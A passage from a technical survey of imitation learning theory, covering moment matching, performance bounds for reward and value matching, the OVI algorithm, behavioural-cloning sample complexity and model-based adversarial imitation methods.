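Summing this over K rounds cancels every D term except the first and last. The average error is then at most D(x*, x₀)/(ηK), so reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε rounds. Unlike mirror descent, which responds to the opponent's last move, the proximal step already accounts for the worst reward against the new visit counts.

In practice the learner solves the dual problem, which is a single concave maximisation over the cost weights and Q together. It then updates the policy with the same exponential formula as online apprenticeship learning. But Q comes from the joint maximisation, so the algorithm doesn't evaluate the old policy or alternate between policy and cost updates.

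Viano and colleagues handle large state spaces by assuming a linear MDP, in which the transition probabilities are linear in known features of the state and action. Every policy's Q-function is then linear in those features, so the learner needs to estimate only one weight per feature. They also assume that the learner's behaviour covers every feature well enough to estimate its effect, so they don't need an exploration bonus.

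Solving each round's problem from samples takes a lot of data. The full guarantee requires about 1/ε⁵ observed transitions and 1/ε² expert trajectories. Reducing ε tenfold multiplies the number of transitions by 100,000, whereas in online apprenticeship learning it multiplies the number of episodes by 100. But the amount of data needed depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. An offline variant keeps the policy close to the expert's instead of the previous round's, and learns from recorded data alone.

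### A quantum version

In 2025, Ambainis and Lim returned to the 2004 maximum margin method and asked how much a quantum computer could speed it up. Their quantum algorithm needs the same number of rounds as a classical version with approximate subroutines, but each round scales differently. Writing S and A for the numbers of states and actions, and ignoring logarithms, the time per round is of order

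classical: (k + SA) / ( (1−γ)⁷ ε⁶ (ε² − ε_RL) )

quantum: (√k + S√A) / ( (1−γ)¹⁶ ε²⁴ √(ε² − ε_RL) ),

where ε_RL is the planner's error. The speed-up is quadratic in the number of features and the number of actions. There is none in the number of states.

However, the quantum algorithm's running time grows much faster than the classical algorithm's as ε shrinks and γ approaches 1, mostly because of the step that trains a classifier to find w. For a classifier tolerance τ, the classical subroutine takes time proportional to 1/τ², and the quantum one takes up to 1/τ⁸. The proof requires τ to be about (1−γ)²ε³, so 1/τ⁸ becomes 1/((1−γ)¹⁶ε²⁴).

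With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and a much smaller planner error, these factors make the quantum bound about 10²⁶ times worse. The quantum algorithm saves only a factor of √k, so the number of features k would have to reach about 10⁵² before its bound was smaller. Both are upper bounds, so the actual running times could be closer. The projection method finds w by subtraction, without a classifier, so a quantum version of it might avoid most of this overhead.

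The algorithm also assumes quantum access to the transition probabilities and a quantum memory that holds all the features. It estimates μ_E the same way it estimates the learner's feature expectations, which requires a quantum circuit for the expert's policy. A human driver can't supply one, so the designer would have to average recorded trajectories, as Abbeel and Ng did.

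## 2021 onward: moment matching as a common framework

Imitation methods differ in how they measure the distance between learner and expert. In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) grouped these methods by whether they compare rewards or long-run values, and by whether they compare them in the learner's states or the expert's. They proved a performance bound for each group that doesn't depend on the particular algorithm.

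### Moments and the distance between two behaviours

A moment is the expected value of a test function f(s, a) under a policy, here summed over an episode. Feature expectations are k such moments, one for each feature. Swamy and colleagues use episodes of T steps with no discounting and rewards between −1 and 1. T replaces 1/(1−γ), so T = 100 roughly corresponds to γ = 0.99.

To compare two behaviours, take a class F of test functions and find the one whose expected totals differ most:

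max over f in F of ( E_expert[ Σ f(sₜ, aₜ) ] − E_learner[ Σ f(sₜ, aₜ) ] ).

Statisticians call this an integral probability metric. It is like comparing two towns by finding the question on an approved list where their average answers differ most, then reporting that difference. Adding questions to the list can increase the reported difference but not reduce it.

The 2016 cost-class objective has this form. Feature matching is the case where F contains every weighted sum w·φ with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, so it is moment matching with linear test functions.

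An integral probability metric needs only plain averages of f, which are easy to estimate from samples. ValueDICE, a 2019 method that learns from recorded data, also has to estimate the average of an exponential. A few large values can dominate that average, so it is hard to estimate well from small samples.

*A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning* (Swamy, 2021) gives a practical reason for taking the maximum. A designer rarely knows which measure of difference suits a task, and minimising the worst case over a class of measures covers all of them.

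This turns imitation into a zero-sum game between a learner and a discriminator, which picks f. Swamy and colleagues assume that F contains −f whenever it contains f, so the learner can do no better than match the expert, as in MWAL with a negated copy of every feature. The framework therefore doesn't describe how MWAL and LPAL beat a weak expert when the designer knows the signs of the feature weights.

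### Three ways to write the performance gap

Let J(π) be the expected total reward of policy π. As with the cost classes of 2016, if F contains the true reward, the gap J(π_E) − J(π) is at most the maximum difference defined above. In this approach, called reward matching, the learner has to run its policy in the environment or a simulator to estimate its own average, but it can estimate the expert's from recorded demonstrations.

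The alternatives use action values. Qₜ^π(s, a) is the expected reward from step t onward for an agent that takes action a in state s and then follows π. Imagine an agent that follows the expert for the first t steps and the learner afterwards. With t = 0 it behaves like the learner, and with t = T like the expert. Raising t by one changes who chooses a single action, in a state that the expert has reached, and the learner still finishes the episode. Adding up the effects of these T changes gives the whole gap:

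J(π_E) − J(π) = E_expert[ Σₜ ( Qₜ^π(sₜ, aₜ) − Qₜ^π(sₜ, π) ) ],

where Q(s, π) is the average of Q(s, a) over the learner's actions in s. This identity is known as the performance difference lemma.

Every state in this formula comes from the demonstrations, so the learner can compare its actions with the expert's without acting in the environment. But it doesn't know Q^π, which depends on the reward, the environment and its own policy. It therefore has to plan for the worst case in a class F_Q that contains the action values of every policy under every allowed reward. Swamy and colleagues call this off-policy Q matching.

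The imaginary agent can also follow the learner first and the expert afterwards, which gives

J(π_E) − J(π) = E_learner[ Σₜ ( Qₜ^E(sₜ, π_E) − Qₜ^E(sₜ, aₜ) ) ],

where Q^E stands for the expert's action values. The states now come from the learner's own runs, which may go where no demonstration went. The learner therefore needs an expert who can say what they would do in those states. In return, the class of test functions has to contain only the expert's action values. This is on-policy Q matching, or interactive value matching.

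In the three-action example, all three comparisons give the same answer because an agent makes only one choice, always in the start state. They give different answers when an action affects which states the agent must act in later.

### How the bounds grow with the length of the task

Each formula sums T terms, one per step. Let ε be the average mismatch per step left after training, as a fraction of the largest possible mismatch.

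Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the expert's and learner's average rewards at a step can differ by at most 2. Reward matching therefore leaves a gap of at most 2εT. Action values lie between −T and T, so each term in offline value matching can be as large as 2T, which gives a bound of 2εT².

In interactive value matching, the bound depends on how much reward is lost when the learner takes one wrong action and the expert then takes over. Swamy and colleagues call a problem H-recoverable if this loss is below H for every state, action and value function in the class, which gives a bound of εHT. H is small when a driver who drifts out of lane can steer back, and close to T when the mistake sends the car off a cliff.

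With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bounds are:

| Method | What the learner needs | Bound | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward matching | Demonstrations and the environment | 2εT | 0.2 |
| Offline value matching | Demonstrations only | 2εT² | 20 |
| Interactive value matching, H = 1 | The environment and an expert to query | εHT | 0.1 |
| Interactive value matching, H = 100 | The environment and an expert to query | εHT | 10 |

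Swamy and colleagues use a problem called CLIFF to show that the powers of T are unavoidable. One action sends the agent over an edge into a state it can never leave, and the agent receives a penalty of 1 for that action and for every later step. The expert never takes that action.

Suppose a learner takes the fatal action only in the first state, with probability ε. Its expected loss is εT in total, or ε per step, and the mismatch measured by reward matching is about the same size. For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the expected total loss is 0.1.

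Offline value matching allows a much worse learner. Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert in only one of the T states on the expert's path, and falls there with probability εT, here 10%. The mismatch averaged over all T steps is still about ε, but the learner loses εT², or 10. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) reports a 2020 lower bound, also with a T² factor, on the number of demonstrations needed to learn from recorded data alone.

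For interactive value matching, the published lower bound is only of order εT, so it doesn't settle whether the factor H is necessary. A second problem, LOOP, illustrates a small H. A wrong action takes the agent from a good state to a bad one, and one correct action takes it back. The demonstrations never include the bad state, so an offline learner may stay there until the episode ends. An expert who can answer questions would tell the learner to go back at once, so H is 1.

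### What the reward bound hides

ε measures different things in the bounds 2εT and 2εT², so the first isn't necessarily better. In the two-state example from the section on linear programming, an agent can stay in state s or leave for state e and remain there. If each step in e incurs a loss of 1 and the expert always stays in s, a learner that leaves with probability 0.001 at each step loses about 4.8 over 100 steps.

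This learner errs 0.1% of the time in the expert's states, so its offline mismatch is at most 0.001 and the bound on its loss is 20. Reward matching also counts the time spent in e, so the learner's reward mismatch is 0.048, which gives a bound of 9.6 on its loss. The learner would have to cut its error rate to about 0.002% to reduce its reward mismatch to 0.001.

Swamy and colleagues prove a general version of this. In some problems where mistakes are irreversible, a fixed error rate κ leads to a performance gap on the order of κT² between the learner and the expert, even if the learner can query the expert. They conclude that neither reward matching nor interactive value matching works for all such problems.

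Reward matching can also require a much harder search than matching values at given states. In a tree where each of A actions leads to a new state, the learner has to consider about A^T trajectories over T steps. With four actions and 20 steps, that is about a trillion. Matching values at given states means choosing among four actions at each of 20 points, or 80 options. The 2004 algorithms leave the search over trajectories to the planner.

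### Where earlier methods belong

DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, runs the learner, records what the expert would have done in each state the learner visited, adds these answers to the training data and retrains. SQIL, from 2019, trains the learner by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for demonstrated actions and 0 for the learner's own.

| Group | Earlier methods | New in 2021 |
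|---|---|---|
| Reward matching | The 2004 algorithms, maximum margin planning, maximum entropy, GAIL, SQIL | AdRIL |
| Offline value matching | Behavioural cloning, ValueDICE | AdVIL |
| Interactive value matching | DAgger | DAeQuIL |

MWAL and LPAL with negated copies of the features also belong with reward matching. GAIL fits less closely, because its classifier score isn't a difference between two averages. Swamy and colleagues say GAIL solves the reward-matching game or a related one.

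The offline bound also applies to behavioural cloning, although it has no adversary. If the learner's action probabilities differ from the expert's by ε on average in the expert's states, the relative mismatch on any test function is at most ε, so the gap is at most 2εT². A method with a different fixed loss has such a guarantee only if a small loss also rules out large mismatches on the other test functions.

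The framework also describes how to solve the games. One player changes slowly and keeps its regret low over all rounds, while the other gives its best reply in each round. In MWAL the reward weights change slowly and the planner gives the best reply, whereas in GAIL the policy changes slowly and the classifier approximates the best reply. For finite problems, Swamy and colleagues prove that either arrangement comes close to the solution in a number of rounds polynomial in T and 1/ε. When the policy gives the best reply, they add an entropy bonus, which lets the algorithm return a single policy instead of a mixture.

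All of this assumes that the learner can evaluate the test functions. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) considers experts who act on information that the learner cannot see. The test functions may depend on that information too, so the learner cannot play the game directly.

### AdVIL, AdRIL and DAeQuIL

Swamy and colleagues built one practical algorithm for each group.

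AdVIL, for offline value matching, trains two neural networks, a policy and a discriminator, on recorded demonstrations. The discriminator adjusts the function f to widen the difference between f(s, a) for the learner's actions and for the expert's, and the policy adjusts its actions to narrow it. The discriminator's learning rate is 100 times the policy's, which keeps the discriminator close to a best response to the current policy.

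AdRIL, an algorithm for reward matching, computes f from stored data with a formula instead of training a discriminator network. In its simplest form, after k rounds, the reward is 1 for each demonstrated state-action pair, about −1/k for pairs from the learner's earlier runs, and 0 elsewhere. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then improves the policy. SQIL uses a similar reward, but it stays fixed as the learner improves.

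DAeQuIL modifies DAgger. After each round of questions to the expert, it trains a new test function to separate the learner's latest actions from the expert's answers. It stores this function with the states from that round and retrains the policy on all stored states and functions.

The 2021 experiments used two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, with five runs per method. AdVIL matched ValueDICE and behavioural cloning on most tests. It converged in 50,000 training steps on HalfCheetah and 100,000 on Ant, compared with 500,000 for ValueDICE, but its performance could collapse if training continued. AdRIL beat GAIL on both robots and did not collapse suddenly as SQIL did. On HalfCheetah, it needed far fewer demonstrations than behavioural cloning.

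These tasks were a weak test of the theory because errors evidently didn't compound much. With 25 demonstrations, plain cloning scored 2,083 on HalfCheetah, where the expert scored 2,154, and 2,526 on Ant, where the expert scored 2,585. AdRIL needed careful tuning of how often it updated the reward, and a different way of sampling its stored data on each robot.

DAeQuIL did about as well as DAgger at landing a simulated spacecraft. It did much better at steering a drone through a forest, where the expert sometimes swerved left around a tree and sometimes right. DAgger learned the average of the two and flew into the first tree. DAeQuIL used two moments, a warning of an imminent crash and the size of the change in heading. The expert made large changes in heading whenever the warning was on, so the drone learned to swerve in either direction.

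The result depends on that choice of moments, which required the same kind of knowledge as choosing features did in 2004. It also depends on DAgger's squared-error loss, which makes DAgger average the two directions.

### OVI: learning one step at a time

The 2021 bounds show how much a remaining mismatch can reduce performance, but not how many queries a learner needs to remove it. They also don't fully explain why queries help. In 2024, Foster and colleagues showed that the apparent advantage of querying over cloning disappears if the learner's model can represent the expert's policy accurately.

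*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where the learner can't represent the expert's policy, for example when a small network learns from a large one. Its algorithm, OVI, does interactive value matching with a class 𝒬 of candidate value functions, and requires only that 𝒬 contain the expert's true action values.

A value function can be much simpler than the policy behind it. In one of their examples, the expert reads a string of n bits and applies a complicated rule to choose between two equally good actions, while a third action is bad. Someone copying the policy has to learn the rule, and a policy class that covers every possible rule needs at least 2ⁿ − n − 1 bits to specify one member. For n = 20, that is about a million bits. A class of value functions with two parameters covers all these experts, because an action's value doesn't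 depend on the rule.

The obstacle to interactive value matching is that the learner's states depend on its policy. Changing the policy at an early step changes where the learner goes later, so the expert's answers no longer come from the right states. OVI avoids this by learning the policy for step 1, fixing it, and only then moving on to step 2. At each step it does the following:

1. Run the fixed policies for the earlier steps n times, record the state each run reaches, and ask the expert for an action there.
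2. Start with equal probabilities for all actions.
3. Find the Q in 𝒬 that gives the expert's answers the largest average advantage over the learner's current actions.
4. Multiply the probability of each action a in state s by exp(ηQ(s, a)), where η is a step size, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for K rounds, and use the average of the K policies.

Step 4 is a multiplicative update like MWAL's, but here it changes the policy instead of the reward.

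The theorem uses ε for the performance gap the designer will accept. Let A be the number of actions, |𝒬| the number of candidate functions and Q_max the largest possible total reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, OVI comes within ε of the expert after a number of expert queries of order

T⁵ Q_max⁴ · log A · log(|𝒬|/δ) / ε⁴,

apart from smaller logarithmic factors.

The powers come from two parts of the proof. A regret argument like MWAL's requires K to be of order T²Q_max² log A/ε². K rounds can produce about |𝒬|^K different policies, because each policy can depend on up to K functions from 𝒬. The sampled states must give accurate estimates for all these policies at once, which takes about T²Q_max²/ε² · K log|𝒬| queries at each of the T steps.

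For a task with ten steps, four actions, a total reward of at most 1, a million candidate functions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 23 billion queries. A variant called OVI+ reuses the expert's answers and collects new runs of the learner in every round. Its bound is about 1.7 million queries, but the bound on the learner's runs is still in the billions. Both figures leave out constant factors.

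### Why recorded data and rewards are not enough

Viano and colleagues also prove that the interaction is necessary. They construct a family of two-step tasks in which 𝒬 contains only two functions, one of which is always correct. Any algorithm that learns from recorded demonstrations alone still needs a number of trajectories proportional to the number of states divided by ε.

In a three-state example of the difficulty, the expert always starts by choosing "plus", which ends the task safely. Choosing "minus" leads to a second state with two actions, one safe and one with a loss of 1. The expert would choose the safe action there, so "plus" and "minus" have the same value under the expert's policy. But the demonstrations never reach the second state, so a learner can't tell from them which action is safe.

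A learner that derives its policy from the value functions alone has to treat plus and minus equally. Half the time it reaches the second state, where it has to guess. In at least one of the two possible versions of the task, it loses 1/4 or more on average, however many demonstrations it has. Asking the expert once in the second state would reveal the safe action.

Cloning would copy "plus" and incur no loss in this example. It has difficulty when its model can't represent the expert's policy. Viano and colleagues tested the prediction by running this example 500 times with SPOIL, a 2025 algorithm that learns value functions from recorded data. SPOIL's average loss stayed constant, while OVI's fell to zero.

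Knowing the reward function is not enough either. In another family of two-step tasks, every task has the same known reward, but each has a different set of actions that lead to the rewarding states. A learner that doesn't know the transition probabilities needs a number of episodes proportional to the number of states divided by ε, even if it can query the expert. This limits reward matching in unknown environments. The 2004 algorithms avoid the problem by assuming the learner can compute or simulate the effects of its actions.

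### Smaller learners

The main experiment used four standard control tasks: CartPole, Acrobot, LunarLander and Pendulum. Each expert was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. The learners also had two hidden layers, with widths from 2 to 64 units. Behavioural cloning and SPOIL received 10 expert trajectories, while DAgger and OVI had 10 rounds in which the expert labelled the learner's own trajectories. Viano and colleagues ran every method with 50 random seeds.

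At width 64, cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks, but they got worse as the network shrank. OVI had the highest average score at every width and still performed well at width 2. SPOIL generally deteriorated faster than OVI. This fits the theory, because SPOIL needs a network that can represent the values of every policy it might produce during training.

The cause of OVI's lead varied by environment. On CartPole and Acrobot, the two value-based methods clearly beat the two that copy actions. On LunarLander and Pendulum, the two methods that query the expert did best, so DAgger beat SPOIL.

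The tested program differed slightly from the algorithm in the theorem because it trained one policy for all steps instead of a separate policy for each. Viano and colleagues also found that it worked better when they added the expert's trajectories to its data. Network width is only a rough measure of whether a model can represent a policy or a value function. The experiment supports the idea that small learners benefit from matching values, but it doesn't test the theorem's assumption directly.

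A further test compared OVI and DAgger on an artificial task with many equally good policies. OVI's reward approached the expert's much faster than DAgger's did. DAgger's trajectories became steadily more like the expert's, while the difference between OVI's trajectories and the expert's stayed constant. As in feature matching, OVI earned the expert's reward without reproducing the expert's behaviour.

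Viano and colleagues also apply OVI in theory to language models that learn to reason from worked solutions. The reward-hedging algorithm of Joshi and colleagues has to search over complete responses, whose number grows exponentially with their length. OVI chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but it needs an expert model that it can query and a network that can estimate the expert's chance of success from any partial response. Viano and colleagues leave open whether this works in practice.

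## Demonstrations, interaction and behavioural cloning: results from 2010 to 2026

Under the 2021 bounds, for the same mismatch ε, a learner loses at most 2εT over T steps if it matches rewards, but up to 2εT² if it only copies actions. This seems to favour matching, but the two methods may need very different numbers of demonstrations to reach the same ε.

### Cloning as classification

Early feature matching needs a planner and a list of features that can express the reward. In *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification* (2010), Syed and Schapire studied what performance can be guaranteed without either. Their learner trains one classifier for each of the T steps to predict the expert's action from the state, then takes the predicted actions.

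Suppose each classifier disagrees with the expert at most a fraction ε of the time in the states the expert visits, and every reward is between 0 and 1. Syed and Schapire proved that the performance gap is then at most 2√ε · T². If the expert's value is within Δ of optimal, the gap is also at most 4εT³ + Δ. Halving ε halves the 4εT³ term but lowers the first bound by only 29%. They concluded that good experts are easier to imitate, because fewer demonstrations give the same guarantee.

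The square root comes from how the proof handles experts who randomise. The proof separates out the states where the expert takes the learner's action with probability below 1 − ε₁, which make up at most a fraction ε/ε₁ of the expert's visits. The bound for the two kinds of state together is (ε₁ + ε/ε₁)T², which is smallest when ε₁ = √ε.

A more direct argument avoids the square root. By the union bound, the probability that the expert ever acts differently from the learner during an episode is at most εT. Because the learner is deterministic, every run without such a difference is at least as likely under the learner as under the expert. The gap is therefore at most εT · T = εT², however well the expert performs. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves the same bound for randomised learners too.

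To guarantee a gap of at most 10 when T = 100, the first 2010 bound requires an error rate of one in 4 million. The second requires one in 400,000, even for an optimal expert, and the direct bound requires one in 1,000. So the 2010 theorems don't establish that good experts are easier to imitate, though a later result supports the idea.

### States that nobody demonstrated

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* gives the number of demonstrations needed for a small error rate in tasks with S states and T steps, where the expert's policy can differ at every step. If the expert is deterministic, a cloning learner copies it perfectly at each step in every state that the data contains for that step, and can make mistakes only in the other states.

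A state that the expert visits with probability p is missing from m demonstrations with probability (1−p)ᵐ. It therefore adds p(1−p)ᵐ to the expected error rate. This is at most about 0.37/m, because common states almost certainly appear in the data and rare ones add little error. Summing over all S states gives an error rate of order S/m, and hence a performance gap of order ST²/m.

When the dynamics are unknown, no learner can beat this rate in the worst case, even if it can query the expert during m episodes of its own. In a state it never visited while learning, it has no information about what the expert would do or where each action leads. So the factor T² in these problems isn't specific to cloning, and DAgger can't remove it.

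If the expert randomises, the learner can copy the observed action frequencies. The paper shows that the gap is then of order ST² log(m)/m, but only on average over possible data sets. In the three-action example, the share of action a in 100 demonstrations from the mixing expert is typically off by about five percentage points. When only the first feature matters, choosing action a too rarely loses reward and choosing it too often gains some. These losses and gains cancel on average, but a designer has only one data set, and the error from a single data set shrinks as 1/√m. This explains why later papers report that randomising experts require many more demonstrations.

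### Copying where possible, matching elsewhere

A learner that knows the dynamics can do better. The 2020 paper's algorithm, MIMIC-MD, combines copying and matching for a deterministic expert:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves.
2. Copy the expert in every state that appears in the first half.
3. From the second half, estimate how often the expert visits each state-action pair on runs that have already passed through a state missing from the first half.
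4. Among the policies that do what step 2 requires, choose the one whose own visits on such runs are closest to these estimates.

Step 4 is feature matching with one feature for each state, action and time step, but it applies only to the runs where copying is not enough.

Ordinary matching has to estimate the expert's distribution over S states at each step, with an error of order √(S/m) per step, or T√(S/m) in total. In MIMIC-MD, at most a fraction St/m of runs have reached a missing state by step t. Estimating this part of the distribution gives an error of order √(S/m) · √(St/m) = S√t/m, which adds up to order ST^1.5/m over all steps.

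The table compares the three rates for 100 states and 100 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. The largest possible gap is 100.

| Demonstrations | Cloning | Matching all visits | MIMIC-MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 million | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

Matching has a better guarantee than cloning when there are fewer than about ST² demonstrations, and a worse one when there are more. The 2020 paper conjectures that ordinary matching can't achieve MIMIC-MD's rate, because it may depart from the expert even in states where the data show what the expert does. LPAL did this in the two-state example, when it left a state where the expert had stayed in every demonstration.

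*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) showed that a convex program can implement MIMIC-MD efficiently. It also proved that the factor T^1.5 is unavoidable when there are three or more states.

Their main example has four states. At each step, the agent has a chance of about 1/m of reaching a fork, where one action leads to a permanent reward and the other to none. At about 37% of the steps, none of the m demonstrations reaches the fork, so the learner can only guess which way the expert would go. Each guess affects the chance of later reward by about 1/m. The errors of t independent guesses partly cancel, so they add up to about √t/m by step t, and to T^1.5/m over an episode of T steps. A learner that doesn't know the dynamics can't arrange for its errors to cancel, so they can add up to t/m by step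 t.

If the expert is known to be optimal and only one branch of the fork ever gives a reward, a single demonstration at the fork reveals the right choice for every step. Rajaraman and colleagues used this to reduce the gap for this example to order T log(mT)/m. They also showed that for any one state at any one step, some policy matches the expert's probability of visiting it to within an average error of order 1/m, regardless of the task's length. The policy depends on the state chosen, and they left open whether one policy can do this for all states at once, which would reduce the general gap to ST/m.

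### Replaying the expert

Demonstrations are noisy because the expert and the environment may both behave randomly. A learner with a simulator can remove much of the environment's noise. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the start state, and this action leads to a state with a feature value of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The average feature value over 25 demonstrations is typically off by 0.1. But the learner can see the action in one demonstration and then simulate it 10,000 times, which reduces the typical error to 0.005.

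Rajaraman and colleagues explain MIMIC-MD's advantage in the same way. Simulated runs are as good as new demonstrations until they reach a state where the expert's action is unknown.

In 2022, Swamy and colleagues turned this into a practical method called replay estimation. It clones the expert and runs the clone many times in the simulator. It then estimates the expert's moments from these runs where the clone is reliable, and from the original demonstrations elsewhere. Finally, it applies ordinary moment matching to the combined estimate. Unlike the bootstrapping method of Boularias and Chaib-Draa, it doesn't assume that the expert acts optimally in unfamiliar states.

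### Log loss and the length of the task

The tabular results assume that the policy is learned separately for each state at each step, but most practical policies share parameters across states and steps. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that with such sharing, the number of demonstrations that cloning needs can be independent of the task's length. Their learner minimises the log loss, which is the sum of −log π(a | s) over all the demonstrated actions.

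The log loss measures error over whole trajectories. A trajectory's probability is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for every policy, so the policy with the lowest log loss makes the demonstrated trajectories most likely.

For a deterministic expert and a finite class Π of deterministic policies that includes the expert's, a short argument gives the result. Suppose a candidate policy disagrees with the expert at some point in a fraction q of episodes. It agrees with all m demonstrations with probability (1−q)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−qm). By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that fits all the data has

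q ≤ ln(|Π|/δ) / m.

A learner that picks one of these candidates can earn less reward than the expert only in episodes where it acts differently. If the total reward per episode is between 0 and B, the gap is at most B · ln(|Π|/δ)/m, which doesn't explicitly depend on the number of steps.

The horizon T can still affect the number of demonstrations needed through B, the maximum total reward, or Π, the set of possible policies. With 100 states, four actions and one policy for all steps, ln|Π| is about 139. If B = 1, reaching a gap of 0.1 takes about 1,400 demonstrations, ignoring δ. If the policy can differ at each of 100 steps, ln|Π| and the number of demonstrations are 100 times as large. If each step can also earn a reward of 1, then B = T and the factor T² returns. The 2020 lower bound therefore still holds, but it applies to tasks where the learner must learn something new at every step.

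For experts who randomise, the result uses the squared Hellinger distance D², a measure of the difference between the expert's and the learner's trajectory distributions. It falls as 1/m when the class contains the expert's policy and is not too large. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the resulting bound on the gap as of order

√(V · D²) + B · D²,

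apart from logarithms. V adds up, over all steps, the average squared difference between the value of the expert's chosen action and the expert's average value in that state. If V is positive, the first term dominates and the gap falls only as 1/√m. If V is zero, the gap falls as 1/m.

V is zero for a deterministic expert, who takes only one action in each state. It is also zero for an optimal expert who randomises, because all the actions they take are equally good. For the mixing expert, V is 0 under the weights (0.5, 0.5), which make a and b equally good, and 0.24 under (1, 0). This strengthens the case for Syed and Schapire's idea. Good experts do have a better guarantee, because their random choices don't affect the reward.

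A long task is therefore no longer a general reason to prefer matching over cloning, because cloning can reach a very small mismatch with few demonstrations if a compact policy class contains the expert. Matching can still have an advantage if the learner knows or can explore the dynamics, if the reward is simpler than the policy, or if the policy class doesn't contain the expert.

### When the model can't represent the expert

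The extra action d from the discussion of maximum entropy shows how far the two objectives can diverge. Its features equal the mixing expert's totals, so a learner that always takes d earns the expert's reward under every weighting of the features. But the demonstrations contain only a and b, so "always d" has infinite log loss. If the model can represent only deterministic policies, every candidate has infinite log loss once both a and b appear in the data, and minimising log loss does not favour the one that earns the expert's reward.

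Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the log-loss analysis to policy classes that don't contain the expert. Their bound on D² includes the distance from the expert to a reference policy in the class and a term that depends on the largest ratio between the two policies' trajectory probabilities. This ratio is infinite if the expert sometimes does something the reference policy never does.

Matching instead requires the true reward to be in the reward class. If it is, and the learner can use any policy, the gap is at most twice the largest error in the expert's estimated value under any reward in the class. If the learner has to choose from a limited set of policies, the bound also includes the mismatch of the best policy in that set, which is zero for "always d".

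In continuous control problems, cloning errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite a 2025 result by Simchowitz and colleagues that shows this for learners that use only recorded data and return smooth policies whose randomness doesn't depend on the state, as cloning often does. Matching avoids this growth if the reward class contains the true reward and there are enough demonstrations to estimate values under it.

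Moulin and colleagues designed SPOIL (2025) to gain some of this flexibility from recorded data alone. It alternates between updating a value function to separate the expert's actions from the learner's and using mirror descent to make actions with higher estimated values more likely. But SPOIL must be able to represent the values of every policy it might produce. Viano and colleagues point out that this condition restricts the environment's dynamics, and that a designer can't meet it just by choosing a richer class of value functions. OVI avoids the condition by querying the expert.

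### Demonstrations and interaction in common units

Other recent methods match the expert while exploring an unknown environment. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) compares several of them with cloning:

- MB-TAIL (Xu and colleagues, 2023) learns a tabular model of the environment and matches the expert in it.
- BRIG (Viano and colleagues, 2024) works in linear MDPs with d features.
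- OPT-AIL (Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses general classes of rewards and value functions.
- MB-AIL, the 2025 paper's own algorithm, uses general classes of rewards and environment models.

Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025) give bounds for discounted linear MDPs in which the learner sees the expert's states but not the actions.

In the table, the total reward in an episode is at most 1, and ε is the performance gap the designer will accept. S, A and T are the numbers of states, actions and steps; in the discounted case, T is 1/(1−γ). "Log(policies)" is the logarithm of the number of candidate policies, and likewise for rewards, models and value functions. W limits the size of the reward weights. E measures how hard a class is to explore, and its definition varies between papers. σ² is the variance of an episode's total reward under the relevant policies, and σ_E² is the same variance for the expert.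 The entries omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Assumptions | Expert trajectories | Environment interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning (2020) | Tabular, deterministic expert | ST/ε | None |
| MIMIC-MD | Tabular, deterministic expert | S√T/ε | None, but the dynamics are known |
| MB-TAIL | Tabular, deterministic expert | S√T/ε | TS²A/ε² |
| BRIG | Linear MDP | d/ε² | T²d³/ε² |
| Moulin, Neu and Viano | Discounted linear MDP, expert's states only | W²/ε² | T^2.5 d³/ε² |
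| Cloning with log loss | Class contains a deterministic expert | log(policies)/ε | None |
| Cloning with log loss | Class contains a randomising expert | σ_E² log(policies)/ε² | None |
| OPT-AIL | Classes contain the true reward and values | log(rewards)/ε² | T² E log(rewards × values)/ε² |
| MB-AIL | Classes contain the true reward, dynamics and best policy | σ_E² log(rewards)/ε² | σ² E log(models)/ε² |

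The main difference between the general methods is that the number of demonstrations needed grows with the size of the policy class for cloning and with the size of the reward class for matching. An optimal policy depends on both the reward and the dynamics. A cloning learner has to infer their combined effect from demonstrations, whereas a matching learner can learn about the dynamics by interacting with the environment.

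If the 100-state task uses one policy for all steps and has 1,000 candidate rewards, MB-AIL's formula gives about 170 demonstrations for ε = 0.1. This takes the variance to be 0.25, the maximum for a total between 0 and 1. Cloning a deterministic expert takes about 1,400 demonstrations for the same ε. Matching's requirement grows as 1/ε², faster than cloning's, so cloning needs fewer demonstrations once ε is below about 0.012. The tabular case also favours matching for rough results and cloning for precise ones.

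MB-AIL improves on OPT-AIL mainly by taking advantage of low variance. In each episode it does the following:

1. Run the current policy and add the data to its record.
2. Update the reward with a low-regret algorithm, which raises it where the expert collects more than the learner.
3. Keep every model of the environment that explains the record nearly as well as the best one.
4. Choose the policy and model that together promise the highest value under the current reward.

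Step 4 is deliberately optimistic. If the optimistic prediction is wrong, the learner finds this out by running the policy and can then rule out the model. The final policy is a mixture of the policies from all episodes, as in MWAL.

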